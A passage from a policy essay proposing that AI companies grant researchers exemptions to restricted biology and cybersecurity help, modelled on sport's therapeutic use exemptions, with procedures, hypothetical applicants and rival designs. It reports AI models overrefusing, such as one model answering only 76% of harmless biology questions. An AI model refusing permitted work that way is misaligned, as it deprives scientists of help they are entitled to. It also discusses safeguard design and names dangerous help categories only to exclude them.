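The company also has to decide whose weaker models count as alternatives. In the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1, a model that anyone can download, gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 restricted questions. The test should cover only the company's own models, because if scientists had to try every rival's model first, hardly anyone would qualify, and the rule would push them towards the models with the weakest safeguards. A restriction may still be useful when another model answers the same questions, though critics can fairly doubt it. The benchmark recorded only whether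 a model supplied what the question asked for, not whether the answer was correct, and a stronger model's help may be far more useful.

The criterion on earlier rule-breaking fits AI poorly because past misconduct rarely creates a need for AI help, whereas past doping can create a medical need. One exception would be a laboratory that acquired a pathogen illegally and now wants help working with it. More often, misconduct matters because it suggests that the company shouldn't trust the applicant, so the criterion is partly a check on identity.

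Sport refuses an exemption to a former doper, however ill he is. An AI company shouldn't be so strict with a laboratory that has broken the rules, because people nearby would suffer if a pathogen escaped. The company could refuse to help with the research but still explain how to contain the pathogen and whom to notify. It should also ignore conduct that broke no rule at the time, such as a biologist's use of an earlier, unrestricted model. Similarly, under sport's 2027 standard, an athlete needs no exemption for drugs she took before anti-doping rules applied to her.

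Even if the TUE criteria were adapted well to AI, they would leave out the danger to other people. TUE committees don't consider whether a treatment is safe, because a bad choice mostly harms the athlete who takes it. A careless virologist can infect others, so an AI exemption should also require the biosafety certificate that GovAI proposes. Some help should stay unavailable whatever the need. *BioTIER* puts detailed advice on evading DNA synthesis screening in its most dangerous category, and recommends that companies remove such material from training data and refuse requests for it. The only exception is for researchers who check that the removal worked.

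### The procedure

The table sketches a procedure for applying these criteria, with illustrative time limits.

| Part | Rule for an AI exemption | Failure or weakness in sport |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Three reviewers, at least one from outside the company | One doctor reportedly approved Froome's application alone |
| Independence from sales | Reviewers earn nothing from approvals, and sales staff can't contact them about a case | Baseball accepted prescriptions from team doctors until 2008 |
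| Limits by project | The exemption names the people, topics and systems it covers | Wiggins allegedly received a stronger drug than his illness required |
| Expiry | The end of the project or 12 months, whichever comes first | Exemptions had no maximum length before the 2027 standard |
| Log review | Software compares all of a user's requests with the project, and people check what it flags | Athletes could combine three inhaled drugs, each within its own limit |
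| Withdrawal | Immediate suspension, then a reasoned decision within seven days | The UCI didn't sanction three riders who had declared nothing in 1999 |
| Appeal | People who took no part in the refusal hear the case | Nevada won't consider testosterone even for a man who has lost both testicles |
| Recognition between companies | Companies share verified facts but make their own decisions | The Austrian shooter lost her medal because her national exemption didn't count in Odense |
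| Published counts | Yearly figures by tier, outcome and reason for refusal | Baseball gave Congress its figures only when it faced a possible subpoena |
| Outside audit | Auditors reread a random sample of approved applications | Hackers, not auditors, exposed Wiggins's exemptions |

A large company can afford enough staff to have three reviewers assess each application. If each reviewer spent an hour on every one of 10,000 applications a year, the work would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 full-time staff. Finding virologists who don't compete with the applicants may be harder, but WADA lets organisations keep a pool of experts and choose a panel for each case, which makes it easier to leave out an applicant's rivals.

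Companies can also reduce the number of applications by narrowing the ban first. Anthropic reported that its newest cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because it had started letting ordinary users search for vulnerabilities.

A hospital under cyberattack can't wait three weeks for a decision. The company could give the hospital's security team 72 hours of access while a person watches the log, and decide on the application afterwards. This resembles a retroactive exemption, except that the company would see the use as it happened instead of relying on a later account. Virology shouldn't have this emergency route, because the company can't take back a dangerous answer and vaccine research can usually wait three weeks.

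A more serious worry is that reviewers with a long queue will approve anything that looks plausible. Auditors could check for this by submitting fake applications. If the reviewers catch 45 out of 50 fakes, their true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. A test of that size is too imprecise to show that a program is safe enough for the most dangerous biology, but it would easily identify a panel that approves everything. The fakes would have to be as good as a capable criminal's applications, or the test would overstate how well the reviewers catch real ones.

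WADA's general principle is that an exemption should last as long as the treatment. It also sets a ten-year maximum, which was missing from the second draft, WADA's *2027 International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions* (2025), and added later. Ten years would be far too long for AI because companies replace their models so often. An AI exemption should also end early if the company's ordinary model becomes good enough for the task.

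Reviewing logs raises a privacy problem. Wybitul acknowledges that linking requests to real identities risks surveillance and leaks, and recommends privacy-preserving tools such as Clio, which Anthropic uses to monitor how people use its models. Such tools can help, but someone will sometimes have to read a virologist's actual requests to judge whether she has strayed from her project. The company could limit this to flagged requests and a small random sample, and bar the reviewers from working for her competitors.

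The application files need protection too. The Fancy Bears leak is a reason for the company to store as little as possible, but Richard Freeman's stolen laptop shows the risk of keeping only one copy of a record. A university could keep the full project file, with a backup, while the company stored only its decision and a reference number. Auditors would need access to both sets of records.

Refused applicants should receive reasons. WADA requires a written decision that clearly explains any refusal and tells the athlete about her rights of review and appeal. A company worried that explanations would teach criminals what to fix can name the criterion an applicant failed, such as permission from a system's owner, without revealing how it spotted a forged contract.

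Sport also offers a model for appeals that needs no new law. If the organiser of a major event refuses an exemption, the athlete can appeal to an independent body that the organiser sets up or appoints. An AI company could do the same. Applicants would reasonably distrust judges the company chooses and pays, so the judges should have fixed terms and publish their decisions without names.

Recognising each other's exemptions is riskier for companies than for sports bodies, because the companies' standards differ so much. Across the 52 models in *BioTIER*, refusal rates on restricted questions ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. If companies had to honour each other's exemptions, applicants would go to the most lenient one. Companies should instead accept each other's checks of basic facts, such as a scientist's identity and biosafety certificate, and decide for themselves what to unlock.

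AI developers should warn each other about proven misuse, but they shouldn't share lists of refused applicants, because one reviewer's mistake could then shut a scientist out of every leading model.

Publishing the number of applications and refusals would be a start, but those counts can't show whether exemptions lead to harm. GovAI proposes a central register of AI-related biological incidents and near misses. If the register recorded whether the people involved had exemptions, researchers could compare exempt users with other users, which nobody has managed to do properly in sport.

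### A university virology group applies

A hypothetical group of six at a Portuguese university is developing a live vaccine against a common respiratory virus. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, GPT-Rosalind's academic plan is for laboratories at American universities, so the Portuguese group would need a business agreement to apply. Under a need-based scheme, the group's location would matter only if reviewers couldn't verify its records.

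The group's leader sends the biosafety committee's approval, a letter confirming a three-year grant, and current biosafety certificates for her staff. She also sends 20 questions from the project. Two outside virologists read answers from the weaker and stronger models without knowing which is which. They find the weaker model adequate for 14 questions, and the other six all concern redesigning a protein on the virus's surface to make it more stable. The panel decides each part of her request separately.

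| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help growing the virus | No exemption | The weaker model is adequate |
| Help stabilising the surface protein | Approved for 12 months | The project requires it, and the weaker model falls short |
| The same help for any respiratory virus | Refused | The approved project covers one virus |
| Help finding changes that let the virus escape the vaccine | Refused | Too dangerous, whatever the need |
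| Access for a visiting plant geneticist | Refused | She has no role in the project |

The request about escaping the vaccine is the hardest to decide. A responsible vaccine designer wants to know how the virus might evade her vaccine, but the answer would also help someone make a virus that evades it. She meets all four translated criteria, and only the limit on the most dangerous help rules out her request. The panel could suggest testing the vaccine against variants already in circulation. That may be a poor substitute, in which case the scheme would refuse an honest applicant with a real need, as CAS did with the shooters.

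The panel would reject the whole application if the biosafety approval had expired, if the group had obtained its virus without the required permit, or if the leader couldn't say who would use the model.

Someone also has to confirm that the six people work on the vaccine. For its subscription plan for scientists, Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add the other researchers, according to *Expanding support for scientists*. That is sensible for a discount, but for restricted biology the university's biosafety officer should confirm each name, because the head of the laboratory benefits from getting more of her staff access.

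OpenAI's terms for biology research contain useful safeguards, including channels for reporting misconduct and regular reviews of who has access. But they require most customers to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms. A cautious university might refuse to sign, leaving its scientists without access for a reason unrelated to their need or conduct.

Reviewing individual projects would not be new for these companies. Researchers can already apply to Anthropic for up to $50,000 in credits per project. A review for restricted biology help would have to be stricter, but applicants could reuse much of the same project description.

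Four months into the project, the group starts asking about a closely related virus. The software flags the change, and a reviewer asks the group's leader to explain it. The panel could have allowed for this from the start by naming a few related viruses in the exemption, provided the biosafety committee had approved work on them, much as a diabetic athlete's exemption can allow for a varying insulin dose.

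### An independent bug hunter applies

A hypothetical security researcher works alone and earns her living from bug bounties. She has found a way to crash a popular file-transfer program and suspects that an attacker could use the same flaw to take over a server. The program's maker pays the full bounty only for a working exploit.

Anthropic's Defense tier, the only one open to individuals, would let her confirm the flaw but not develop an exploit for it. Under a need-based scheme, she could prove her need without an employer. She would send a record of the crash, her public profile with her earlier reports, and the maker's bounty page, which lists the tests it allows. She would also send the request that the Defense tier refused, and a reviewer would rerun it to confirm the refusal.

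The bug hunter has no organisation to attest that her devices are secure and that she has passed a background check, but Anthropic could provide some of that security itself. It could run a copy of the file-transfer program in a sealed environment with no internet connection, and let her use the stronger model only there. She could still memorise the exploit and sell it, so the exemption should cover only this flaw, expire after 30 days, and require her to tell the program's maker about the flaw within a week of confirming it.

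Like a testing firm with a new client each week, she couldn't file a full application for every job. The panel could instead review her background and past work once a year. For each new target, she would submit the bounty page, and software would check that the page was real and covered that target, sending only doubtful cases to a person.

The panel should refuse the exemption if she found the flaw by attacking a customer's server without permission. She would then want the exploit to profit from a discovery she shouldn't have made. The reviewer should still tell her to report the crash, which she can do without an exploit.

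It should also refuse requests for ways to hide the exploit or keep control of a server after a restart. A bounty report doesn't need these, and OpenAI's trusted tier for defenders blocked both. If the program controlled power stations, she would need the operator's permission as well as a bounty page.

A program based on reputation would probably turn away a newcomer with no earlier reports. Under a need-based exemption, a genuine crash and a valid bounty page would document his need, and the sealed environment would limit the damage if the panel had misjudged him.

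### Rival designs

In cybersecurity, OpenAI gives verified defenders broad access while continuing to block clearly harmful activity. It argues that defenders help one another. When a researcher reports a flaw, other companies can keep the faulty code out of new products, watch for attacks and block them while the software's owner prepares a fix. This happens faster when more defenders have access, and attackers can act while a committee is still reviewing applications.

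That argument is strong for everyday work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, where a wrongly approved user gains relatively little. It is weaker for attacks on live systems, where OpenAI itself wants to know whether the tester has authorisation. OpenAI's approach becomes more like a test of need as the work becomes more dangerous.

Wybitul's design combines checks on users with categories of content. In his example, anyone can ask about basic biology, but users must verify their identity to ask about gene-editing protocols and hold a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins. If a company requires these checks only for questions it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose no access and gain a way to get an answer.

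He estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, though a virologist would face those demands all day. Some countries don't issue suitable certificates, so he suggests that companies approve researchers there by hand for now. Without a certificate, a reviewer would have to look at the researcher's work, which is close to a test of need.

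In cybersecurity, some researchers favour differential access, which means deliberately giving defenders an advantage over attackers. An AI company would seek out the defenders whose work matters most to others and who can keep a powerful model secure, rather than wait for them to apply. This would reach those an exemption system misses, such as a small water utility that badly needs help but never applies, just as some athletes never seek treatment.

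The utility may also be unable to protect the model from thieves. A good solution under differential access is for a trusted team to use the model to test the utility's systems and hand over the results, so the utility never needs access itself. But someone has to decide which defenders matter most. Large security firms would probably rank high, but independent bug hunters might not.

*BioTIER* starts from the content instead of the user. It sorts biology into three levels: the most dangerous material, which companies should withhold from almost everyone; dual-use research, which they should open to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them; and ordinary biology, which they should never refuse. This would give companies a common boundary, and most biologists would not need to apply for an exemption. At present, models that are cautious about one level also refuse questions from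 the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the restricted questions than any other model, but it answered only 76% of the harmless ones.

Experts still have to set the boundaries, and models may not follow them. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one of the most dangerous topics. *BioTIER* does not specify who should count as a verified scientist or what her institution must supervise. A company could use *BioTIER*'s levels to decide which help requires an exemption, and the translated criteria to decide who gets one.

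One objection to all these designs is that a few companies would decide which scientists can use the best tools. Even a company with careful reviewers could favour its customers, or refuse a biologist whose work might embarrass it. A government licence would address this objection, because a government could bind every company to the same rules, check records that companies can't see, and let refused applicants go to court.

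Licensing also has serious problems. The American laboratory waited five years for registration, and a sudden ban cut off foreign users in June 2026. Lawmakers could reduce such delays and bans by setting the criteria and appointing the auditors while leaving individual cases to independent panels. The Portuguese vaccine group would still depend on American law for access to American models, though it has no vote in American elections.
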